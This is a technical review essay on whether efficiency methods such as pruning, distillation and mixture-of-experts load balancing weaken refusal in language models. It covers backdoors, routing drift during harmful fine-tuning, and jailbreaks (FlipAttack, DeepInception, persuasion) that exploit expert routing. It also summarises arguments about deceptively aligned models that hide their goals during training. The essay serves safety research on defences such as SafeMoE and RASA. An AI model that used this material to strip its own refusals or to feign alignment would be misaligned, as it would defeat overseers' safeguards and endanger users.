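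*ToxScreen* (2026) reports mixed results. One backdoor made models stop refusing, and removing whole components weakened it faster than it weakened general ability. Deleting individual weights across the network cut the trigger's success rate to about 2%, but left the model too damaged to be useful. Its score on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, fell to about 0.30, where guessing gives 0.25. A second backdoor, which affected sentiment, was harder to isolate. Removing half the structure lowered its success rate from 46% to about 26%, a 43% drop, and lowered MMLU from 0.58 to about 0.44, which reduced the score's margin over guessing by 42%. In some tests this backdoor grew stronger as the model deteriorated.

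These results are hard to count as a gain for safety, because refusal, like a backdoor, is inactive on nearly all text. A method that removes a backdoor because it is rarely used could also remove refusal for the same reason. The view that efficiency pressure helps safety and the view that it harms safety both rest on the premise that rare behaviour can be removed with little loss of performance elsewhere. For pruning to improve safety overall, the backdoor must depend on different weights from refusal, and the engineer must be able to preserve the weights refusal depends on, for example by including harmful requests in the calibration data.

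### Distillation after unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove a capability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. It usually only suppresses the capability, and a little further training brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distillation can make the removal last.

The researchers first trained a model of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, then trained it to perform very poorly on Korean. Its loss on Korean text rose from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Next, they trained a student with random starting weights to imitate this model. They then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps at a range of learning rates and recorded the fastest recovery. The suppressed model quickly recovered its performance on Korean. The student took far longer, in some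 cases almost as long as a model that had never been trained on Korean.

Another of their experiments shows why. Two students imitated a model that had never learned Korean until their outputs almost matched. The student that started from the bilingual model's weights relearned Korean quickly, but the one that started from random weights did not. The bilingual model's weights had kept traces of Korean that did not affect the outputs, so imitation could not pass them on to the student with random weights.

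Since training a student from scratch is expensive, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α)·old weights + α·β·random noise

A higher α made the removal more durable but meant the repair took more computation. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training text. It did less well on a realistic test, removing hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from Gemma-2-2B. With α at 0.25, the knowledge returned more slowly, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. With α at 0.6, the MMLU score ended at 0.25, no better than guessing. The researchers suspect the model was not repaired enough, because they could use only 0.015% as much text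 as Google had used for the original training.

A developer who plans to distil a model anyway could therefore unlearn first and get a more durable result with little extra work. But the study is weaker evidence than it seems that efficiency pressure improves safety. The student in the Korean experiment was the same size as its teacher, so the benefit came from fresh weights and not from a smaller model. Korean made up half the training data, so it was not a rare behaviour. Many students, including all those that Budathoki and colleagues trained, start from an existing chat model and keep its old weights. A student that starts from fresh weights also lacks any refusal that the teacher does not display on the transfer set.

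### Penalising computation

A more speculative argument concerns bad behaviour that nobody planted. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal of its own but behaves as its developers want during training so that training does not change that goal. Such a model needs extra computation to work out what its developers want, whether it is still in training, and when to act. *Deception I ain't got time for that*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that training with a speed prior, a preference for programs that compute less, may therefore select against deceptive ones.

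*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* conjectures that, for a set of tasks that can be solved without deception, the fastest program that reaches a given level of performance is not deceptive. The intuition is that removing the scheming from a deceptive program would always leave a faster program that still does the task.

Hubinger himself disputed this. As Carauleanu summarises the argument, even a minimal circuit, the smallest that can do the job, might be deceptive. The opposite intuition assumes that separate parts of the circuit do the scheming and the task. If the tasks vary enough, the smallest circuit may use a general procedure that works out what to do by pursuing a goal, and that goal need not be the one the developers intended. Removing the procedure would then remove the ability to do the tasks. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment* accepts that deceptive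 models are slower, but objects that a developer who pushed hard enough for low computation would end up with a model that could not compete.

The argument also applies poorly to ordinary neural networks. A network of fixed size performs about the same number of operations per token whatever its weights compute, so training does not reward speed unless something penalizes computation. An early-exit system can do that if it rewards stopping sooner, and pruning-aware training does something similar by limiting the size of the circuit. A load-balancing loss only spreads the same work across more experts, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to help. A penalty on computation would also discourage computation that developers want. Checking whether a request is dangerous is extra work, and if the training tasks include no dangerous requests, the fastest program that solves them does not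 check.

### Questions that divide the three views

Where a model stores refusal matters to all of these views, because efficiency pressure can remove refusal without much loss of general ability only if that ability doesn't need the same weights. *Beyond Safe Data* cites findings that refusal depends on a small fraction of neurons and on a single direction in the network's internal activity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that researchers found such components in particular model families under particular attacks, which doesn't show that safety as a whole can be separated from the rest of the model.

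Guo and colleagues place the damage from harmless fine-tuning in the last layers. Copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying at the first token. That result was close to guaranteed, because almost nothing happens between the final layer and the output. Their recovery experiments are more informative. Ten refusal examples brought unsafe replies back down to 0%. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry", with no training, reduced them from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. Most of what refusal needs had evidently survived the fine-tuning. The same test on a pruned model would help to show whether pruning deletes refusal or only stops it from being triggered.

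If the harm comes from the training data rather than the efficiency loss, adding refusals to the data should help, and changing the efficiency coefficient should not. Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo are relevant to the first prediction. Mixing 500 safety examples into Alpaca lowered the rate of the worst replies from 31.8% to 19.7%, but 1,000 examples did no better (22.1%), and neither came near the original 5.5%. Testing the second prediction would require varying the coefficient while keeping the data fixed.

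Harmless fine-tuning can reduce refusal more than general ability. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 examples, its MMLU score dropped from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss of 31% of its margin over guessing, while the share of harmful requests it handled safely dropped by 74%. For Qwen the losses were 9% and 61%. The gap was also large when they trained Llama on 5,000 examples with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Unsafe replies rose from 6.2% to 44.8%, while MMLU fell only to 65.3%. Training all the weights on the same 5,000 examples reduced MMLU to 28.0%, a general decline large enough to explain the loss of refusal by itself. None of these runs included an efficiency objective, so an efficiency objective can count as a separate cause only if it reduces refusal, relative to general ability, by more than these runs did.

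## What a load-balancing loss does to rare inputs

Load balancing is the easiest efficiency objective to test this way, because only one coefficient has to change. Nobody seems to have published such a test that measures refusal. But the formula for the loss shows which way it pushes the router, and experiments on ordinary text show how much this matters.

### Top-k routing and why it collapses

In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router has a vector for each of N experts. It multiplies a token's internal representation by each vector to get a score per expert, and usually converts the scores into probabilities. The K experts with the highest scores (say, 4 of 64) process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's probabilities. The main loss gives the other experts no gradient from that token, because they didn't contribute to the output.

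Without balancing, a mixture-of-experts router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that starts out slightly better receives more tokens, improves by training on them, and then receives even more. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* calls this cycle self-perpetuating. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, show that an expert's expected number of updates is proportional to how often the router chooses it. An expert chosen for 1% of tokens therefore gets a hundredth of the updates of one that is always active.

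Collapse wastes most of the model's weights. It also slows training, since every step has to wait for the busiest processor. A load-balancing loss addresses both problems, but *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the two problems are not equivalent, because a model may need uneven specialisation while the hardware works best with even loads.

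### The loss and the direction of its pull

The usual form of the loss is

L_balance = a·N·Σ fᵢ·Pᵢ

where a is the coefficient, N is the number of experts and the sum runs over all of them. For a given batch of tokens, fᵢ is the share of assignments that went to expert i, and Pᵢ is the probability the router gave to expert i, averaged over the batch.

If there are four experts, each token goes to one expert, and the loads and average probabilities are both 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, then the sum of their products is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. Multiplying by the number of experts gives 2.08. If every load and probability is 0.25, the result is 1. With a coefficient of 0.01, the imbalance adds 0.0108 to the total loss.

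The load fᵢ comes from counting, so a tiny change in the weights leaves it the same. As Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, the gradient has to pass through Pᵢ instead. Suppose the batch has T tokens and the router gives one of them probability pⱼ for expert j. Differentiating the loss with respect to that token's score for expert j gives

(a·N/T)·pⱼ·(fⱼ − f̄), with f̄ = Σ pᵢ·fᵢ

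Here f̄ is the average load of the experts, weighted by this token's routing probabilities. Training on the load-balancing loss therefore lowers the token's score for any expert whose load is above f̄ and raises it for any expert whose load is below f̄, regardless of how well the expert would handle the token.

The table applies this to three tokens. For each token, the router assigns a probability of 0.7 to the preferred expert and 0.1 to each of the other three. The last column shows the push on the preferred expert's score, before multiplying by a and dividing by T.

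| Token | Loads of experts 1 to 4 in the batch | Push on the preferred expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, prefers expert 1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.504 |
| Rare, prefers expert 2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | +0.168 |
| Rare, prefers expert 2 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.504 |

In a mixed batch, few tokens go to the expert that the router already favours for a rare token, so the load-balancing loss pushes the rare token further towards that expert. If the batch is instead made up of similar tokens, that expert receives many of them, and the loss pushes the token away from it three times as strongly as it pushed the token towards it in the mixed batch.

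When all loads are equal, fⱼ equals f̄ for every expert and the gradient is zero. A load-balancing loss could therefore stop affecting the weights early in training, but it doesn't always. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of a billion weights trained with a coefficient of 0.001. The busiest expert in an average layer still carried 72% more than an equal share.

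Equal loads do not quite minimise the loss, as *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) notes. Suppose a router with two experts gives six tokens in ten probabilities of 0.51 for expert 1 and 0.49 for expert 2, and gives the other four a probability of 1 for expert 2. The loads are 0.6 and 0.4, the average probabilities are 0.306 and 0.694, and the loss before weighting is 0.92, compared with 1 for equal loads. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) shows that replacing the load fᵢ with the average probability Pᵢ in the formula makes equal shares the only minimum. This smooth version is a reasonable guide to the general tendency.

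### Dispersal and crowding

The formula suggests two ways load balancing could harm refusal. Both are inferences rather than findings from experiments on refusal, and both assume that refusal depends on which experts process a request.

Dispersal could happen when the training software measures loads over a small batch. If the batch holds only a few sequences and one is a request for help with making a poison, the request's tokens have much in common, so the router tends to send them to the same experts. This overloads those experts within the batch, and the loss pushes some of the tokens towards less suitable ones. Rarity doesn't make this worse in itself, because the penalty and the main-loss gradient that opposes it both arise only when such a request occurs. The same penalty applies to a page of computer code, so if dispersal harms refusal, it should harm ordinary specialised text too.

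Crowding could happen when the software measures loads over a large batch. An expert that mainly serves rare inputs receives few tokens, so the loss raises its score for ordinary tokens until it carries a full load. If the hypothetical batch of 4 million tokens, of which 400 bear on refusal, is split equally among 64 experts with one expert per token, each expert gets 62,500 tokens. Even if all 400 refusal tokens go to the same expert, they make up 0.64% of its traffic, and ordinary text determines nearly all of its updates. Rarity matters in this case because a rarer input makes up a smaller share of the expert's traffic.

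Crowding might also help, because an expert that received only 400 tokens per batch would get very few updates, and training on ordinary tokens may improve abilities that a good refusal needs, such as grammar. The ordinary tokens do harm only if their updates conflict with refusal.

He and colleagues provide some evidence that rarely used experts are worth protecting. In two open models, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a few experts handled a disproportionate share of the tokens, yet keeping only the top 75% of experts reduced performance by more than 10%. The researchers concluded that "long-tailed" experts, the many that the router seldom chooses, hold knowledge that the frequently used ones lack. Their fine-tuning method lets experts that the new task doesn't need become inactive, and keeps a small number (two worked well) permanently active to absorb knowledge that would otherwise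 stay scattered. It beat earlier methods by an average of at least 2.5% on mathematical and common-sense reasoning. But an expert that mattered for refusal would look unnecessary during fine-tuning on maths, so the method might make it inactive too.

### Small batches against global batches

Developers train large models on many processors, each working on a "micro-batch" of a few sequences. Most open training software computes the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch and then averages the results. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argued that this forces the router to spread almost every document evenly over all the experts. In the paper's method, the processors share their counts of tokens sent to each expert before computing the loss, so that fᵢ describes the global batch, meaning all the sequences that contribute to one update. Each processor sends only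 one number per expert. If the hardware can't process the whole batch at once, a buffer adds up the counts from successive micro-batches.

The table shows the effect on perplexity, a measure of prediction error that equals the exponential of the average loss.

| Total weights | Training tokens | Small-batch balancing (sequences) | Larger-batch balancing (sequences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 8.167 (4) | 8.038 (512) |
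| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 7.347 (4) | 7.198 (512) |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 5.778 (16) | 5.603 (512) |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 5.862 (8) | 5.779 (128) |

Scores on standard tests mostly rose as well. For the 15-billion-weight model, accuracy on primary-school maths problems went from 48.1% to 54.3%.

A larger batch contains both more tokens and more varied ones, so Qiu and colleagues separated the effects of number and variety. They balanced over a random sample of tokens from the global batch that was only as large as a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from the variety of the text, as expected if dispersal is the cause. This is good evidence that dispersal harms performance on ordinary text, and since the penalty doesn't depend on how common a topic is, it probably harms performance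 on rare inputs too. The test texts were general English, Chinese, literature, law, code and maths, and none concerned refusal.

Small-batch balancing is still used because it is faster. The largest model took 1.55 seconds per step with small-batch balancing and 1.64 with the wider balancing, a slowdown of 5.8%, mostly because loads within each micro-batch became uneven. Adding the small-batch loss back at 1% of the weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

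### The size of the coefficient

Lowering the loss's coefficient did little to reduce the harm from small-batch balancing. When Qiu and colleagues cut the coefficient from 0.008 to 0.004, perplexity fell from 8.167 to 8.154, about a tenth of the improvement from widening the batch. Cutting it further, to 0.001, raised perplexity to 8.159. They suggest that very uneven loads leave some of the model's weights underused.

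Other pre-training experiments found the same trade-off. Wang and colleagues tried coefficients of 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, and found that small values let routing collapse while large ones noticeably worsened prediction. *Slicing and Dicing*, by Li and colleagues, compared 0.0001 with 0.01 at five model sizes and found that the smaller value left loads more uneven at every size. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), removing the loss from an ordinary router made training more erratic, although the paper's own modified router reached its best accuracy without the loss.

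Fine-tuning is a different matter, because the experts have already learned their roles. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, fine-tuned three open models of 20 to 30 billion weights, once on maths and once on classifying what users want. They varied only the coefficient:

| Coefficient | Average score on the trained tasks |
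|---|---|
| 0 | 68.5% |
| 0.0001 | 68.1% |
| 0.001 | 66.8% |
| 0.01 | 64.6% |
| 0.1 | 58.6% |

They also tested abilities that the fine-tuning did not target. With a coefficient of 0.1, scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning were 0.9 points lower than without the load-balancing loss, while scores for following explicit instructions, such as a word limit, were 8.5 points lower. Developers train models to follow instructions and to refuse requests at a similar stage, so this is the closest the evidence comes to suggesting that balancing can damage trained behaviour while leaving knowledge almost intact. It is only weak evidence, because scores on the fine-tuned tasks fell by 9.9 points, so the loss did at least as much harm to behaviour that every training example called for. At 0.001, a more usual value, the instruction-following score fell by 2.5 points and the knowledge score rose by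 1.2.

The router's weights appear to have been frozen in these runs. If so, the loss could even out the loads only by changing the representations that earlier layers pass to the router, so freezing the router doesn't stop the loss from changing other parts of the model.

### Specialisation, and when to drop the loss

If refusal relies on specialised experts, load balancing could weaken it by preventing experts from specialising. Guo, Lu and colleagues describe a feedback loop that makes experts less specialised. The load-balancing loss has no direct gradient for the experts in its own layer, but it changes the routing so that they receive tokens they would not otherwise get. The experts then train on overlapping material and become more similar. As a result, the router has less basis for distinguishing between them, and routing becomes even more uniform.

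Several measurements fit this account. Qiu and colleagues found that no expert handled more than 15% of the tokens in code or maths with small-batch balancing, while many experts handled over 20% of the maths tokens with global-batch balancing. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) reports that the router's vectors, one per expert, were nearly three times more similar to one another in a run with the balancing loss. The main loss changes only the vectors of the experts chosen for a token, whereas the balancing loss changes all of them on every token. However, the run with the balancing loss also included a second penalty on the router's scores, so balancing may not explain the whole difference.

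However, experts can have even loads and still differ from one another. Guo, Lu and colleagues added two losses, one rewarding experts for producing different outputs and the other rewarding decisive routing. These reduced overlap between experts by up to 45% and kept the loads as even as before.

Load balancing also doesn't account for how well an expert handles the tokens it receives. Teng, Li and Wen (2026) make this point in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* and propose giving extra weight in training to experts with high losses. When they forced tokens to middle-ranked experts, the increase in loss was 4.3% smaller for a model trained this way than for a standard one. This matters for dispersal because the harm from sending a dangerous request to the router's fifth-choice expert depends on how well that expert can handle it.

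A developer could use the loss early, to prevent collapse, and then switch it off. In *Adaptive and Fine-grained Module-wise Expert Pruning for Efficient LoRA-MoE Fine-Tuning*, Li, Liu and Xu (2026) attached small trainable experts to a model of 0.6 billion weights and fine-tuned it on science questions. The router's choices had almost stopped changing by step 100. Accuracy was 91.45% without the loss and 91.32% with it. With only one run of each, that gap is too small to show that removing the loss helps, but the loss was evidently not needed. Their full method drops the loss after the first pass over the data and removes little-used experts at the same time, so its results don't isolate the effect of dropping the loss.

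The effect of changing the scope of balancing depends a good deal on when in pre-training the change is made. Qiu and colleagues tested this in runs of 100,000 steps. Balancing over 2 sequences throughout gave a perplexity of 7.383, and balancing over 512 gave 7.199. Switching from 2 to 512 after 10,000 steps recovered 54% of that gap, but switching after 50,000 steps recovered only 33%. Switching from 512 to 2 at the halfway point lost 95% of the wider scope's advantage. Refusal training comes after pre-training, so it starts with the routing the model has already learned. A developer who tightened the balancing at that stage could undo much of the model's specialisation.

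### Balancing by a bias

In Wang and colleagues' loss-free method, each expert has a bias that starts at zero, and training repeats four steps:

1. Add each expert's bias to its score for the token, and choose the K experts with the highest totals.
2. Weight the chosen experts' outputs by the original scores, without the bias.
3. After the batch, count how many tokens each expert received and compare the count with the average.
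4. Raise the bias of every expert below the average by a fixed amount u, and lower the bias of every expert above it by the same amount.

Suppose the loads are again 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and u is 0.001, the value that worked best. A token scores 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.55 for expert 2. Each batch narrows the difference by 0.002, so if the loads stay uneven, the token goes to expert 2 after 26 batches. The adjustment uses the previous batch's counts because the current batch's counts would reveal something about tokens the model has yet to predict.

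In Wang and colleagues' tests, perplexity was slightly lower with the bias than with the loss, at 9.50 against 9.56 for a model with one billion weights and 7.92 against 7.97 for one with three billion. In the smaller model, the bias also cut the busiest expert's excess load from 72% to 4%. However, their formula for the loss covers a single sequence, while the bias responds to a whole batch, so the tests may have changed both the balancing method and the amount of text it covers. When Qiu and colleagues balanced both over 512 sequences, the bias did slightly worse than the loss (8.080 against 8.038).

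Later results are less favourable to the bias method. Teng and colleagues trained a model of 10.3 billion weights with each method. The average score on seven tests was 66.3% with the loss and 64.3% with the bias. They set u to 0.01, ten times the recommended value, but the bias also did worse in a smaller model with u at 0.001. Li and colleagues found in *Slicing and Dicing* that loads under the bias method became drastically more uneven as the number of experts grew.

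Balancing by bias avoids dispersing a rare input's tokens across experts if the token counts cover a large batch. The biases apply equally to every token, so a dangerous request incurs no penalty for sending all its tokens to the same experts. This protection weakens when the counts come from a small batch, because the biases then shift with the topic of the most recent batch. Qiu and colleagues recorded a perplexity of 8.521 when they balanced by bias over 4 sequences, which was worse than when they used the loss over the same number.

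Crowding can still happen under the bias method, even without a balancing gradient, because it comes from the tokens an expert receives. An underused expert's bias keeps rising until the router sends it ordinary tokens, whatever the expert was doing before. Those tokens then update its weights through the main loss.

### Safety measurements so far

*Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) varies the load-balancing loss and measures safety, but in separate experiments, so it does not test how the loss affects safety. In pre-training, they compared small models with and without the loss. In a model with 64 experts, the loss spread tokens about as evenly as if 58 experts shared the work equally, compared with 29 without it. They tested these models on reasoning and the use of experts, but reported no safety scores for them.

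The safety scores come from fine-tuning two existing models on a small set of instructions and answers. The researchers trained all the weights, or froze the router or the experts during the first half of training, the second half or both. Automated judges then rated replies to malicious, hateful and controversial prompts. *Bag of Tricks* concludes that freezing the router for the second half gave the least harmful output from OLMoE, the model in which the choice mattered. The judge Llama Guard gives a more mixed picture:

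| OLMoE fine-tuning | Malicious prompts | Hateful prompts | Controversial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained throughout | 57.0% unsafe | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Router frozen in second half | 57.0% | 68.1% | 60.0% |
| Experts frozen in second half | 60.0% | 74.0% | 67.5% |

The published figures also appear to contain a copying error. The OLMoE results for three router learning rates match those for three of the freezing strategies to the last digit. Stable routing may still help safety, but these figures can't establish that, and they provide no evidence about the balancing loss.

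*MoE-RBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes the balancing loss among the settings it examines, and reports that the robustness of mixture-of-experts models, meaning their accuracy on adversarial and unfamiliar inputs, is sensitive to such settings. In separate safety tests, mixture-of-experts models were about as harmful as ordinary models of similar size. Before those tests, the researchers trained every model on everyday instructions with the safety examples removed, so the results provide little evidence about trained refusal.

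### The missing experiment

A direct test would train the same mixture-of-experts model several times on the same data, with load-balancing loss coefficients of 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. Each non-zero coefficient would need a small-batch and a global-batch run, and one more run would balance by bias. All the models would then get the same safety training. The researchers would measure refusal rate, over-refusal, resistance to jailbreaks and general ability, and record which experts handled the harmful requests. A university laboratory with a large computing grant could afford the test using models of about 3 billion weights, the size of Qiu and Huang's smallest.

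If dispersal weakens refusal, then at the same coefficient, refusal should be weaker under small-batch balancing than under global-batch balancing, and harmful requests should be spread over more experts. If crowding weakens refusal, then refusal should weaken as the global-batch coefficient rises, and the bias run should show the same weakness. Later training on harmless text should also damage refusal more in the balanced models than in the unbalanced one. If refusal only rises and falls with general ability across all the runs, the loss poses no special danger to rare behaviour.

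A version needing less compute would repeat Li and Ye's fine-tuning runs on models that already refuse harmful requests, and test refusal at each coefficient. The run with a coefficient of zero would show how much fine-tuning on the harmless data alone reduces refusal. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between refusal rates of 85% and 90% requires about 700 harmful prompts per model. Each coefficient would also need several runs, since two runs with identical settings can differ by chance.

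## Whether refusal depends on the choice of experts, and how routing is protected

Dispersal and crowding can weaken refusal only if refusal depends on which experts process a request. Several studies have tested this, mostly as part of work on protecting refusal during fine-tuning or strengthening it.

Refusal can weaken without any change in routing. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on 100 harmless examples, and the models lost most of their refusals even though they have no experts to choose between. (The "safety routing" in that paper's title refers to a pathway to the model's output.) It is less clear whether a change in routing alone can weaken refusal.

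### Routing drift during fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues measure routing drift on harmful requests with a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

drift = Σ pᵢ·log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The sum runs over the experts in a layer. For each expert, pᵢ is the router's probability in the original safety-trained model and qᵢ is its probability after fine-tuning. The result is zero if nothing has changed. Each term is weighted by pᵢ, so the experts the original model favoured count most. If the probabilities for four experts go from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the drift is 0.25 (using natural logarithms). If the first two experts swap their original probabilities instead, the drift is 1.17.

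The measure tracks changes in the router's probabilities, which don't always match changes in its choice of expert. Suppose the router picks one expert per token. If the probabilities change from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15, the drift is 0.20, but the token still goes to the first expert. A change from 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 to 0.25, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.24 sends the token to a different expert with a drift of only 0.0004.

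Kim's team followed three open models through two kinds of fine-tuning, one on 5,500 everyday instructions from Alpaca and the other on 5,000 dialogues to summarise, mixed with 500 harmful examples. In both cases, drift on harmful requests grew during training and correlated strongly with the harmfulness score. The harmless instructions produced some drift and harm, though the harmful examples produced more drift and much more harm.

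This correlation is weak evidence that drift causes the harm, because the measurements come from successive points in the same training runs, and any two quantities that grow during training will correlate. The main fine-tuning set-up also suggests another explanation, since it trained only a small set of weights added to the attention layers and left the router and the experts frozen. Routing could drift only because the attention layers passed different representations to the router. The experts received those altered representations too, so refusal might have weakened even if every token had gone to its original experts.

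The remedy, called SafeMoE, provides better evidence. It treats the drift itself as a loss and trains the model to reduce it:

1. Before fine-tuning, record the original model's routing for the last token of each of 100 harmful requests.
2. Fine-tune as usual for one pass over the data.
3. Take a round of training steps that reduce only the drift on those 100 requests, averaged over the layers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each further pass.

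A temperature setting controls where the penalty concentrates. Dividing the router's scores by a number below 1 before converting them to probabilities exaggerates the differences between experts, so the penalty falls mainly on the few that the original model ranked highest. The drift steps add little time because they come only once per pass. For the small model OLMoE, they added 17 seconds to a run of 809 seconds, or 2.1%.

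The table gives harmfulness scores on 100 test requests. The first three models were trained on a useful task with 500 harmful examples mixed in, and the last two were trained on 500 harmful examples alone.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| OLMoE, database queries | 0 | 64 | 17 |
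| Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, harmful only | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, harmful only | 7 | 78 | 8 |

OLMoE's score for summaries was 48.9 with the penalty and 49.3 without it. Adding safe examples to the data, a more familiar defence, lowered the model's harmfulness only from 62 to 46. SafeMoE works without showing the model any refusals. Its penalty uses the harmful requests without replies and trains the model only to route them as before.

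Even so, the result doesn't isolate the effect of routing. With the router frozen, the penalty can hold routing in place only by restoring the representations that the router reads, which also helps the experts. When Kim and colleagues trained all of OLMoE's weights, the penalty cut harmfulness from 58 to 2, but it could again act on both the representations and the router. The results in the table also come from deliberate attacks. An efficiency objective applied to harmless data would be more like the Alpaca runs, which had much less harm to prevent.

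### Safety training that works by rerouting

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated a flaw in ordinary safety training by forcing a trained model to use another model's choice of experts. This separates the effect of routing from the effects of everything else in the model.

The flaw arises because training can reduce the loss on a refusal example in two ways. Suppose the router sends a jailbreak prompt to expert A, and the model then refuses with probability 0.1. With expert B, it would refuse with probability 0.95. The loss with expert A is −log 0.1, or 2.30. Training could correct expert A, or it could change the router to send the prompt to expert B, which cuts the loss to 0.05 at once. After the switch, the prompt contributes no gradient to expert A, so A is not corrected, and a jailbreak with different wording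 may still reach it.

The researchers recorded which experts the original OLMoE used in each layer while reading jailbreak prompts. They then made safety-trained versions use those experts while reading the same prompts, but let these versions write their replies normally. For three kinds of jailbreak, the table shows the share of replies that a judge model classified as harmless. "Repaired" refers to the researchers' own method.

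| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary safety training | With original routing | Repaired | With original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Restoring the original routing removed between 51% and 73% of the gain from ordinary safety training. No weights changed between the two conditions, so changing which experts were chosen was enough to weaken refusal in this model. The rest of the gain remained, which means training had also improved the experts or other parts of the model.

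Forcing any model to use unfamiliar routing might disrupt it, and the repaired model only partly controls for this. It lost only 4 to 6 percentage points under the same treatment, but its routing had barely moved from the original. Ordinary safety training had shifted routing on these prompts five to nine times as far, measured by KL divergence, so restoring the original routing was a much bigger change for the ordinarily trained model. A stricter control would also restore the original routing on harmless questions and check whether that model kept its accuracy there.

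The repair, called RASA, alternates between the experts and the router so that neither can compensate for the other:

1. Pair each harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version of the same request that succeeds.
2. For each expert, subtract how often the refused version activates it from how often the successful version does, and select the experts with the largest differences.
3. Freeze the router, and train only the selected experts to refuse the jailbreaks.
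4. Freeze the experts, and train the router to treat jailbreaks as it treats the plain requests.

Liang and colleagues use "safety-critical" for the selected experts, which they aim to correct. Kim and colleagues use the same term for almost the opposite, the experts that harmful requests normally activate and that must be preserved for the model to refuse those requests.

Training against all three jailbreaks together raised the share of harmless replies to 98% or more in OLMoE, and from fewer than 10% to 100% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a stronger model. An attack designed to steer prompts away from the repaired experts succeeded 12% of the time against the repaired OLMoE, compared with 60% after ordinary safety training. But over-refusal also rose, from 5% to 24% in Qwen3 and from 17% to 24% in OLMoE. Ordinary safety training raised it far more, to between 50% and 97% in Qwen3.

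These results don't establish that a particular set of faulty experts caused the harmful replies. When the researchers reset the selected experts in the repaired OLMoE to their old weights, harmless replies fell from 100% to 31%. Resetting the same number of random experts left the figure at 92%. That comparison is less informative than it looks because, apart from the router, only the selected experts had been trained, so resetting any other expert changed nothing. The test does show that the retrained router could not sustain refusal without the retrained experts. In a second test that supports the same conclusion, placing the repaired experts in the original model, with its original router, raised harmless replies from 10% to 74%.

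If different jailbreaks exploited the same few experts, repairing those experts against one jailbreak should protect against the others. The evidence is mixed. Repairing OLMoE against persuasion raised the share of harmless replies to DeepInception from 10% to 58%. The same repair in Qwen3 left the share at 0% for FlipAttack and 6% for DeepInception.

Liang and colleagues also tested SafeMoE's routing penalty against these jailbreaks, and it raised the share of harmless replies from OLMoE by only 6 to 8 percentage points. Preserving routing can protect the refusals a model already makes, but it helps little where the original routing already leads to harmful replies.

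### Spreading refusal over more experts

If refusal depends mostly on a few experts, diverting requests from them can make a model much less safe. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, report that harmful requests rely on a narrow subset of experts, while ordinary requests activate a broad range. Disabling the experts most used by harmful requests generally reduced safety more than disabling random ones. The researchers therefore try to spread refusal behaviour across more experts.

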